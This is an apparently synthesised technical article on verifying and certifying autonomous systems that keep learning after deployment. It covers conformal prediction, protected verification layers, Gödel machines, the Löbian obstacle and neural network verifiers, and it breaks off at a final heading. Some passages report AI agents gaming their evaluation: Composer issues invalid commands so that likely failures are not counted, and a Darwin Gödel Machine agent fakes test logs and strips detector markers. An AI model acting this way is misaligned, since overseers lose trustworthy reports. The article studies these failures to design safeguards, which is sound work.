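# Formal guarantees for autonomous systems that change their own behaviour: verification and uncertainty quantification after deployment

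## What a safety guarantee says, and why an update can void it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions as it works, such as a driverless car, a delivery robot, or a software agent that edits code. Two fields supply most of the formal evidence that such a system is safe. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Uncertainty quantification gives numerical estimates of how wrong a system's predictions may be. Both are usually applied to a finished system, but many systems now keep learning after deployment, so the system in use may differ from the one that was certified.

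A small wheeled delivery robot might cross a town square about thirty times a day. A neural network, the motion predictor, estimates where each nearby pedestrian will walk over the next few seconds, and a planner chooses a speed and direction that avoid those predicted positions. The robot logs every crossing and retrains on its logs each night. The next morning, it uses whatever the training produced.

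Robots similar to this one already work on city pavements. Coco Robotics (2026) said in its announcement of the Coco 2 delivery robot that operating data "continuously strengthens the fleet's AI". The announcement mentions practice in simulation, but no criterion that an updated model must meet. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the robot drives without a remote human driver and reaches 13 miles per hour on roads and bike lanes. Driving on pavements is still hard. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) describes street trials in which a pedestrian walked across a wheeled robot's path twice on every route. The best of three policies reached its goal 90% of the time but avoided the pedestrian only 76% of the time.

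The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. Here the predictor and the planner together make up the policy. An *update* is any lasting change to the policy, to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or to the code and tools around it. The *incumbent* is the version now in use, and a *candidate* is a version that would replace it. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the robot, it might be "while moving, never come within half a metre of a person". A *certificate* is a proof or statistical result that a named version meets a specification under stated assumptions. One such assumption is that the data the system encounters in use resemble the data used to produce the certificate. A difference between the two is a *distribution shift*.

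### Four degrees of change

How much trouble an update causes depends on who makes it, how often, and what it is allowed to change. A frozen system is easy to assess by comparison because its weights and code don't change, so the assessor only has to consider the outside world.

A reissued system changes in batches. Engineers collect data, retrain the model away from the field, test the result and release it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on its users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Even at that pace, Composer is still a reissued system, because each candidate runs through a set of test suites before release.

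An adapting system adjusts its parameters while it operates. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) connected 16 two-armed robots to one shared policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. A central learner updated the policy using both new recordings from the robots and older data, and periodically sent it back to the fleet. Learning typically took a few hours of real-world interaction, and average success reached 95%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the idea to as many as 96 robots, which learn from their own successful runs. People label each run a success or failure and reset the scene, but supply no further demonstrations. Success at packaging a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. Robots in such a fleet may run different versions of the policy at the same time,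 so an assessor may have to consider several deployed versions.

A self-editing system also rewrites its own code, tools or training procedure. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Robo-COP, which comes close to this. A language model writes programs that call either scripted motions or a learned policy, keeps a written memory of what worked, and decides when the policy needs fine-tuning (further training on new data). The programs, the memory and the policy's weights therefore all change during deployment. The training method and acceptance rules stay as the researchers wrote them, so an assessor has something fixed to examine. If the system could rewrite those too, the assessor would have much less to rely on.

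### A certificate in numbers: split conformal prediction

Suppose the makers of the delivery robot want to know how far people stray from their predicted paths. *Conformal prediction* is a method that uses past errors to build prediction sets containing the truth with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with its simplest version, split conformal prediction. Applied to the robot, with one pedestrian per crossing and an acceptable miss rate of 10%, it runs like this:

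1. Divide the logged crossings into two parts, and fit the predictor on one part only.
2. For each of the 99 crossings in the other part (the calibration data), compute the predictor's error: the largest distance, at any moment, between where the pedestrian was and where the predictor had placed them.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.8 metres.
4. Around each newly predicted path, draw a tube with a radius of 0.8 metres.

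On the next crossing, the pedestrian stays inside the tube with a probability of at least 90%. If the planner keeps the robot at least 1.3 metres from every predicted position (the specification's 0.5 metres plus the tube's 0.8-metre radius), the robot meets its specification whenever the pedestrian stays inside the tube. If the pedestrian leaves the tube, the certificate offers no protection on that crossing, though there may be no collision, since the pedestrian may have moved away from the robot.

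In general, with $n$ calibration errors and a miss rate $\alpha$, the radius is the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. The proof is a counting argument. Put the next crossing's error, still unknown, together with the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new crossing from the old, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list (ignoring ties). It stays within the 90th smallest calibration error exactly when it takes one of the first 90 places, and the chance of that is 90 in 100.

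The 90% guarantee holds even with a poor predictor, although its large errors make the tube so wide that the robot can hardly move. The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration and test data must leave their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects what can follow. In practical terms, if someone shuffled the hundred crossing records and removed the dates, the errors would give no clue as to which crossing came last. Ninety-nine crossings on dry days followed by one on ice would fail that test.

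The number of crossings also limits how small a miss rate the data can support. When the formula gives a $k$ larger than $n$, the radius is infinite. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) express this as a minimum sample size of $n \geq (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. A 10% miss rate requires at least 9 crossings, a 1% rate requires 99, and a rate of one in a million requires 999,999, which would take this robot about ninety years at thirty crossings a day.

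### What each form of guarantee permits

The 90% above is *coverage on average over draws*. Coverage is how often a prediction set contains what actually happens, and the average is over both the next crossing and the random draw of the 99 calibration crossings. Once the makers have fixed those 99, the robot has its own true coverage, which may be below 90%. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of this true coverage for continuous errors. With 99 errors and a 10% miss rate, it is a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Roughly 46% of calibration sets therefore leave the robot with true coverage below 90%, usually by a little.

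A tube with good average coverage can also fail much more often for some groups of people than for others. Suppose nine crossings in ten involve adults on foot and the tenth involves a child on a scooter. A tube that holds for 98% of the adults and 18% of the children has 90% coverage overall. The makers can calibrate separately for each of a few known groups, but not for every possible situation. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage for each individual input, whatever the source of the data, must return intervals of infinite expected length.

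A *bound that holds with high probability* accounts for the chance that the calibration data are unrepresentative. An example is "with 95% confidence in the calibration data, this robot's miss rate is at most 10%." The robot may still miss on one crossing in ten, and one calibration in twenty may be unrepresentative enough that the true rate is higher. A simple way to get such a bound is to raise the level $1-\alpha$ by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, which selects a higher place in the sorted list. Here $\delta$ is the chance of a bad calibration. For 99 errors and $\delta = 0.05$, the raised level exceeds 100%, so the radius is infinite. With 1,000 errors, the makers would take the 940th smallest, compared with the 901st under the plain rule. Tighter corrections exist. Ordinary success rates allow a bound of the same form. The phone-packaging policy succeeded in 118 of its 120 trials, or 98.3%.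 If the trials were independent, this supports only the weaker claim that the failure rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

A *proof for every input in a set* holds without exception within that set. An engineer might prove that the network never commands more than a given speed when a pedestrian is between one and five metres ahead and walking at up to two metres per second. The proof does not cover anything outside those ranges, such as a running child. Exact verification of a neural network is also NP-hard, which in practice means that the running time can increase steeply as the network grows. Faster methods over-approximate the network's possible outputs, so they may fail to certify a safe network.

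Weaker guarantees require weaker assumptions. A *long-run average* guarantee limits the share of misses over many crossings, but not when they occur. Adaptive conformal prediction provides this guarantee without assuming anything about how the data arise, by widening the tube after a miss and narrowing it after a success. If the robot makes 300 crossings in ten days and all 30 misses fall on the day of the street festival, the average is still exactly 10%.

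An *asymptotic* result describes only the limit that a system approaches as data or updates accumulate, and permits any number of failures along the way. The long-run average guarantee of adaptive conformal prediction is often asymptotic in this sense. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe another example, an earlier method for robots that update their policies among people. Its safety guarantee holds only once the updates have settled, which may never happen. They seek instead a guarantee that holds in each episode, meaning each stretch of operation between one policy update and the next. This seems the right demand for a robot that retrains every night, because the people it meets on a given day are exposed only to that day's version, and an average over all versions is little use to them.

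### Three ways an update breaks a certificate

A certificate covers only the version of a model that was verified, so it no longer applies once an update replaces that version, even if the update changes each weight only slightly. Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025) observe in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that even benign changes to a model's parameters can have unintended consequences, such as the loss of something it had learned earlier. The usual precautions, such as penalising large weight changes, reduce this risk but can't certify the updated model.

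An update can also cause a fault in a part of the system that it did not change. On 20 August 2025 the driverless-taxi company Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Its cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Once this feature used the new predictions, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the behaviour appeared only with that release. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it finished installing a fix on 17 November, about two months after the first known event. People wrote, tested and issued this update, whereas a robot that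 changes its own predictor every night runs the same risk each time with less scrutiny.

Robo-COP measures the value of scrutinising updates, though only in simulation. On ten tasks, Zhang and colleagues recorded 64.8% success with the learned policy frozen and 65.8% when they fine-tuned it every 30 attempts and adopted each result unchecked. The full system, which trains only when the data seem to warrant it and tests each candidate before adoption, reached 73.8%. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the tests from that of better-timed training. The tests are also empirical checks, partly judged by a language model, so passing them provides no formal guarantee. The system does account for stale evidence in one way. Its memory can include advice against using the learned policy for some grasp, and after every completed trial of a candidate, the system marks such advice as unverified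 for the version now in service.

An update can also void the certificate without changing the certified part, by changing the data the robot encounters. Suppose the nightly training changes only the planner, which now crosses the square faster. The predictor and the 99 errors are unchanged, so the 90th smallest error is still 0.8 metres. But people hurry, hesitate or step back when a robot approaches them faster. If a quarter of them now stray more than 0.8 metres from their predicted paths, the tube covers 75% of crossings. The old and new crossings are no longer exchangeable, because people behave differently in them.

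This is a *policy-induced shift*, a distribution shift caused by the agent's own change of behaviour. Weather or a new city can also shift the data for a robot whose policy is fixed, but its makers can then collect new crossings and recalibrate. When the policy itself changes, recalibration becomes circular, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem. New errors give a new radius, the new radius makes the planner drive differently, and people respond by moving differently, which changes the errors again. Their solution relies on a bound on how much people's paths can change when the policy changes by a given amount.

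Finally, the robot retrains on its own logs, which are also the natural source of calibration data. Split conformal prediction requires the predictor to be trained on a separate part of the data. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) explains that calibration errors reflect predictive ability because the calibration sample was not used in training. If the nightly training includes the 99 calibration crossings, the errors on them shrink even if the network gets no better at predicting new pedestrians' paths. In the extreme case, the network memorises all 99 paths, so every calibration error is zero, the tube has no width, and nearly every new pedestrian walks outside it. Choosing the best of many candidate predictors by their scores on the same crossings causes a similar but milder problem, even when none of them trained on those crossings.

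Learning can also corrupt the record. Cursor's training pipeline at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. A failure rate estimated from the filtered data would therefore have fallen. They fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as negative examples.

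The straightforward remedy is to collect new data from crossings made under the new version, which were not used to train or select it. At thirty crossings a day, the delivery robot needs more than three days to make 99, and by then it has retrained three times.

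## Deciding what the agent may rewrite, and asking for a proof of each change

The delivery robot retrains faster than its makers can collect fresh evidence about it, so they must decide beforehand what the nightly training may change. Anything that stays fixed needs assessing only once. A cautious rule would let training change only the weights of the motion predictor. Research systems go much further. In ADAS, a system for designing software agents, one agent rewrites a single function of another but stays unchanged itself. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Its changes include better tools for viewing files and a new step that validates its own patches.

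### The parts that need protection

The agent must not control how it is judged, however much else it may rewrite. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose testing updates statistically and put four things in what they call a protected verification layer: the evaluator that scores the candidate against the incumbent, access to the confirmation data (fresh data reserved for the final decision), the code that issues certificates, and the accounting of the error budget. The *error budget* is the total probability of wrongly accepting updates, divided among successive decisions.

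If training can edit the evaluator, changing the scoring may be the easiest way to improve the score. For example, the robot's evaluator might count close passes to people. An edit that made it ignore faint detections would lower the count without changing how the robot drives. Changing a single line of the certificate code could make it approve everything. The confirmation data need protection from reading as well as editing because, like calibration data, they lose their value once a predictor has trained on them.

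Suppose the makers allow a 5% chance of ever accepting a useless update, but the robot restarts each night and loses its record of earlier tests. Each night's candidate then gets a new test with a 5% chance of error. After thirty useless candidates, the chance that at least one has passed is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%, if the tests are independent. Wu and colleagues therefore require the system to reserve part of its error budget before it sees any results, and to keep a record of what it has used through restarts and failed attempts.

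An agent may tamper without bad intentions, because training favours whatever raises the score, and tampering may do that. Sakana AI's researchers noticed that their agent sometimes wrote fake logs of software tests it had never run. They set it to work on this fault and scored each version with a detector that looked for special markers in the logs. One version improved its score by removing the markers, against explicit instructions. Because changing the detector's input was enough to raise the score, the delivery robot's protected layer should also include the logging software, the clock and the code that measures distances to people.

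Protecting the evaluator also prevents the system from repairing a bad one. People have to do it, and Wu and colleagues point out that a certificate issued under the old rules does not authorise new ones. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, offers a more flexible arrangement for a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs), in which each level determines how the level below it runs. A person, a language model or a search procedure proposes a change together with a proof, and a small trusted checker, the gate, admits the change only if the proof meets the gate's policy.

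In Amin's worked example, the policy is that whatever already worked must keep giving the same result. One proposed change makes the expression (2 3 4), normally an error, multiply its numbers and return 24. The gate accepts this change because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof can show that it preserves old results. The system may also change a gate's policy, but only through the gate one level up, and somebody must still be responsible for the highest gate in use. The example's policy suits code better than a motion predictor, because a predictor is retrained to change its answers.

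### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a much stricter condition for each change. His machine must first prove that a rewrite is worth making, but it may rewrite any of its code, including the code that approves rewrites.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which for the robot would be the predictor and planner. It also has a set of axioms. These describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what the designers know about the environment, which events bring rewards or costs, and the machine's own initial code. They define a utility function too, typically the expected total reward from the present time $t$ to the end of the machine's life $T$:

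$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

A proof searcher runs small programs that build proofs from the axioms. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording the observed contents of memory, so they can't insert an invalid step.

Alongside each proof, the searcher prepares a program that would carry out a rewrite. The machine runs this program only after proving that

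$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1)$$

where $t_1$ lies slightly in the future, because checking the proof takes time. The right-hand side covers more than keeping the old code forever. A machine that doesn't switch continues to search, and may find something better tomorrow. Proving the inequality therefore means proving that the rewrite beats waiting for any alternative the searcher might find later. This is the sense in which Schmidhuber's theorem calls every accepted rewrite "globally optimal". He also gives a version with $\geq$ in place of $>$, under which the machine accepts any change that provably makes things no worse. That is closer to what someone certifying a robot would ask for.

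The theorem assumes that the designers can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. This isn't enough for a real robot, because consistent axioms can be false. An axiom that no pedestrian ever exceeds two metres per second can be consistent with the others, but a planner proved better from it may be worse in a square where people run. The guarantee also covers utility rather than safety. If the reward for fast delivery outweighs the penalty for close passes, the machine will correctly adopt a planner that passes people more closely. Schmidhuber's framework does allow a worst-case utility function, so the designers could build a hard limit into it.

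Finding proofs can also take a very long time. The initial searcher gives a proof-writing program of $l$ instructions, drawn from $K$ possible ones, a share of its time proportional to $K^{-l}$. It takes longer than the fastest such program by at most a constant factor, but with ten possible instructions and a program thirty instructions long, that factor is $10^{30}$. The machine could rewrite its searcher to reduce this, but only after finding a proof that it should. It must also ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove. A Gödel machine can reason about chance, since its axioms may be probabilistic. As Wu and colleagues note, the practical difficulty is getting an adequate model, and then a proof, for a complicated learning system.

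### The Löbian obstacle

Rewriting the proof searcher raises another difficulty, because the value of the rewrite depends on changes that the new searcher will approve later, which the old one can't predict. The natural argument for the rewrite is that the new searcher will approve only what it has proved. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explained why a consistent system cannot in general rely on this argument, a problem they called the Löbian obstacle after the logician Martin Löb.

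Suppose an agent, the parent, reasons in a formal system $T$ that includes basic arithmetic, and takes only those actions that $T$ proves safe. The parent is considering a successor that works the same way. Since the parent doesn't know what the successor will do, it needs the general principle that, for any action $a$, if $T$ proves that $a$ is safe, then $a$ is safe. Pick any action $a$ and suppose $T$ can prove this principle for it.

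1. Add to $T$ the assumption that $a$ is unsafe, and call the enlarged system $T^+$. If $a$ is unsafe, the principle implies that $T$ has no proof that $a$ is safe. So $T^+$ proves "$T$ does not prove that $a$ is safe".
2. That statement amounts to "$T^+$ is consistent". If assuming that $a$ is unsafe led to a contradiction, $T$ could prove by contradiction that $a$ is safe, and the converse also holds. So $T^+$ has proved its own consistency.
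3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So $T^+$ is inconsistent.
4. Assuming that $a$ is unsafe therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that $T$ proves that $a$ is safe.

These steps used no facts about $a$, so a parent that had the principle for every action could prove every action safe, including driving into a crowd. Any sensible $T$ would also prove that driving into a crowd is unsafe, so $T$ would be inconsistent. The parent can still check one particular proof and act on it, but it can't remain consistent if it accepts in advance every proof that its successor will ever find.

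Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, investigated how hard it would be to build an agent that gets round this. They worked in Botworld, a grid world whose robots can inspect, build, destroy and program one another. The agent consists of an elaborate, untrusted suggester, which proposes a command together with a proof that the command is no worse than a default, and a simple verifier, which checks the proof and falls back on the default if the check fails. The goal was for the agent to replace itself with a provably safe agent of the same design.

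One partial solution they describe is descending trust. The parent reasons in a system $T_{100}$ that can prove the principle for a weaker system $T_{99}$, which can prove it for $T_{98}$, and so on. Each successor gets a weaker logic than its parent until the sequence runs out, which would take 100 nights for a robot that replaced itself every night.

Model polymorphism avoids the countdown by replacing the number with an unspecified symbol. Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, explains that the agent then has to prove an action safe only for some arbitrary number of later steps, which the proof system treats as unknown. This is hard to implement because the suggester's proofs must include formal definitions of Botworld and the utility function, all inside a copy of the logic, and the existing software slowed down disproportionately as definitions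 accumulated. Kumar and Fallenstein had a partial proof that their design was correct, and estimated that a working agent would take four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools. Two years later, Kumar told Creighton that the team had built much of the infrastructure and better understood what a prototype would require.

Kumar also saw promise in logical inductors, algorithms from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. A system could then be highly confident in its future conclusions without proving that they will all be true. But the main guarantees of logical inductors are only asymptotic.

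A simpler solution is to keep the verifier fixed. People then assume that its logic is sound, so the system never has to prove it. However, the agent can't adopt a more powerful logic without outside approval. This seems a minor limitation for a delivery robot, whose job doesn't require one, but it would matter far more for a system that had to keep improving its own reasoning without supervision.

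### Compilers that compile themselves

Verified compilers show that a program can help build its own successors and still have a proof of correctness. A compiler translates programs from a language that people write into one that a machine runs. A typical correctness theorem for a compiler is that every program it produces behaves in the same way as the source program. A compiler is itself a program, so the theorem also applies when it compiles its own source code. The resulting compiler behaves as its source code prescribes, so it is correct too, and by induction so is every later generation. The developers of CakeML, a compiler for a programming language in the ML family, have achieved this. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, can't compile itself because it translates C but is written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq.

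In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described what can go wrong without such a proof. Someone alters a compiler so that it inserts a backdoor into a particular program and copies the alteration into any new version of itself. They then delete the alteration from the source code. Every later version of the compiler built with the altered one still contains the alteration, although no source code shows it.

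The task is tractable because the specification is exact and stays the same in every generation. The compiled program must behave in the same way as the source program, and what that means doesn't depend on external conditions such as the weather or what pedestrians do. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because the compiler doesn't use its own proofs to approve anything. People prove the theorem in a separate proof assistant, whose soundness they assume.

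The method also allows a search for improvements. CryptOpt randomly rearranges the machine instructions of cryptographic programs and keeps the fastest version it finds. A checker that the developers have formally verified then confirms that this version computes the same mathematical function as the original, so the search can try any rearrangement without risking correctness. The designers also built the search and the checker to work together, so that valid programs should pass. This test has no equivalent for a retrained motion predictor, because the new predictor is supposed to give different and better answers than the old one.

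Even here, the specification can leave out something important. Two versions of a braking program may give identical outputs while one takes 0.3 seconds longer, and a theorem about outputs alone would permit the slower version. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 45 centimetres in that time, most of the half-metre that its specification requires.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the model of the world

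In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed that developers of AI systems in general should aim for guarantees with three components: a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Some of these proofs would bound the probability of harm, so the world model need not be deterministic.

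The delivery robot already has its half-metre specification. For a world model, assume that pedestrians walk at up to two metres per second in any direction, and that the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and then slows at 1.5 metres per second squared. The robot needs 1.2 seconds to stop and travels 1.05 metres in that time, while a pedestrian walking straight towards it covers up to 2.4 metres. If the robot starts to react whenever someone comes within $0.5 + 1.05 + 2.4 = 3.95$ metres, it meets the specification. An engineer could prove this for every starting position and every path the model allows.

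If a child runs towards the robot at four metres per second, the robot reacts when the child is 3.95 metres away, as designed. After about two-thirds of a second, the gap falls below half a metre while the robot is still moving. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no child runs towards the robot.

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the guarantee is only as good as the model, which is true of any proof about a physical system. The model can be made more cautious, but allowing for runners at four metres per second raises the reaction distance to 6.35 metres, and the robot would hardly ever move in a busy square. A monitor can also compare the model with the sensor readings and stop the robot when they disagree. This helps with errors that build up gradually, but less with the running child, who leaves very little time between the first sign of a problem and the violation.

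Learning makes the objection stronger. A policy-induced shift can make the world model wrong even if nobody edits it. If the robot refits the model to its own logs each night, a few quiet weeks without children could lower the assumed top speed. More candidates would then pass the proof without being any safer. The world model therefore belongs in the protected layer with the evaluator. A reasonable rule might let new data widen the model's bounds automatically but require a person's approval to narrow them.

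### What cheaper proofs change

The work in Botworld took specialists years, and until recently the effort of writing proofs was reason enough to dismiss most proposals of this kind. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a team of Claude agents had written in eleven days using the proof checker Lean. The run used about six billion output tokens, and Anthropic reports that the finished proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* gives its length as 13 million lines. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant for the same task, told the outlet that the result reveals a great deal about what formalisation can now do but nothing about mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how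 a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof with more general tools by November.

The company Axiom Math has used agents to formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents turned about 7,654 pages into roughly 16 million lines of checked code.

These results make Kumar and Fallenstein's estimate of four person-years look out of date. They also suit a design in which a small trusted checker reviews changes from an untrusted proposer. Amin expects language models to propose both the changes and their proofs, and the models can be unreliable as long as the checker rejects every invalid proof.

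Specifications have not become easier to write to the same degree. The people running the Fermat project wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. That line was enough because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, and a separate program could confirm that it matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. For the delivery robot, the corresponding statement would have to define a person, a distance and what counts as moving, and no library contains agreed definitions to compare it with. The agents that formalised the Stacks Project started from a text that mathematicians had been writing since 2005. Nobody has written the equivalent for how people walk across a town square, and much of it would consist of measurements, which a proof cannot replace.

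Easy proof search may even make a poor specification more dangerous, because the search will find whatever the wording permits. A robot that parks across a doorway and never moves again satisfies the requirement "while moving, never come within half a metre of a person". Engineers would have to add further requirements, such as not blocking exits and finishing deliveries, and each addition is a judgement about what people want from the robot.

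Speed is also still a problem, because each new version of the agent needs its own proof. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took eleven days, and the delivery robot would have produced eleven new versions of itself in that time. Specialised neural network verifiers can prove narrower properties much faster, but they too need a precise statement of what to prove.

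## Re-verifying a neural network controller after its weights change

A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output that meets the condition. When the delivery robot's weights change overnight, the makers can run the verifier again before the robot goes out. Whether that is practical depends on how long a proof takes and how much of the previous proof still applies.

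### Bounding the outputs and splitting the inputs

Suppose a network with two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, sets the robot's speed $v$ (in metres per second) from the distance $x$ to the nearest pedestrian (in metres):

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x-4), \qquad v = 0.5\,h_1 - 0.5\,h_2$$

The network is nonlinear because it replaces negative values with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The makers want to prove that the robot never drives faster than 1.8 metres per second when the pedestrian is between one and five metres away. Because the network has only two neurons, they can see from its formulas that the speed rises steadily from zero at one metre to 1.5 metres per second at four metres, then stays there. Nobody can read a network with thousands of neurons in this way, so verifiers compute bounds instead.

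The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values through the network one layer at a time:

1. The distance $x$ lies between 1 and 5, so $x-1$ lies between 0 and 4, and so does $h_1$.
2. $x-4$ lies between −3 and 1. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The speed is greatest when $h_1$ is as large as possible and $h_2$ as small as possible, so it is at most $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 0 = 2$.

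This bound exceeds the limit, although the actual speed never does. $h_1$ reaches 4 only at five metres, where $h_2$ is 1, so no distance produces the combination in step 3. The method tracks each neuron's range but discards the fact that both neurons depend on the same distance.

Cutting the range of distances into smaller pieces reduces the error. The verifier halves any piece that fails and tries again:

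| Distance (m) | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Upper bound on speed (m/s) | Within 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 2.00 | No |
| 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 3 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 2.00 | No |
| 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 0 | 1.50 | Yes |
| 4 to 5 | 3 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 2.00 | No |
| 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.75 | Yes |
| 4.5 to 5 | 3.5 to 4 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.75 | Yes |

The four pieces that pass cover every distance from one to five metres, so the property holds. This procedure, called branch and bound, records its cuts as a tree, with the full range at the root and the passing pieces as the leaves. If the verifier finds an actual input that breaks the limit, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample. Tighter limits take more work. To prove a limit of 1.6 metres per second, the verifier would need pieces no wider than 0.2 metres beyond the four-metre mark.

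Splitting the input ranges works well when there are only a few inputs. As Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, it scales badly to images with thousands of pixels, so verifiers usually split on neurons instead. One branch assumes that the neuron's input is negative, which makes its output zero, and the other assumes that it isn't, which makes the output equal to the input, so the neuron is exactly linear in both. Splitting on every neuron would make the analysis exact, but $n$ neurons can produce $2^n$ cases, so choosing well which neurons to split first saves a lot of time.

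### What current verifiers can handle

A better bound can also avoid the need to split. Linear relaxation bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, so it retains the link to the input. For any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $h_2$ is at least $\alpha(x-4)$. Since $h_1$ is exactly $x-1$ over this range, the speed satisfies

$$v \;\leq\; 0.5\,(x-1) - 0.5\,\alpha\,(x-4)$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the right-hand side reaches 2 at five metres, which is no better than before. With $\alpha = 1$, the terms in $x$ cancel, and the bound equals the exact maximum of 1.5 metres per second at every distance without any cuts.

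The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent (repeated small adjustments that improve the bound), which is the α part of its name. In larger networks, some looseness remains whatever slopes it uses, so it still needs branch and bound. The β part includes the assumptions made in each neuron split when calculating the bounds, so they tighten as the tree grows. α,β-CROWN runs many of these calculations in parallel on graphics processors.

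α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition in both 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to the tool that discards parts of the problem already proved safe, which cut the running time by more than half on one family of control problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

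Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. These networks advise aircraft on which way to turn to avoid a collision, and each has five inputs and 300 neurons. The original verification runs took between seconds and days per problem, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them.

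One benchmark more directly relevant to control contains neural safety certificates, which are networks meant to show that a controlled system will stay within its safety constraints. Each network must satisfy the required property throughout a bounded set of states described by two to six variables. Three tools solved all twelve problems, and half of the certificates were faulty. These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

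Verifiers can also handle much larger networks if the property is narrow enough. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Those problems concern small pixel changes to particular images, and proving that a camera system always detects people is a very different task. On image classifiers with only 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the problems left after the proposers had removed the easiest. It is therefore realistic to verify the delivery robot's speed controller, which has few inputs, but its camera network can realistically be verified only for local properties, such as those about small changes to a particular image.

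Verifiers sometimes give wrong results. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Rounding errors can also change the verdict in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Reusing yesterday's proof

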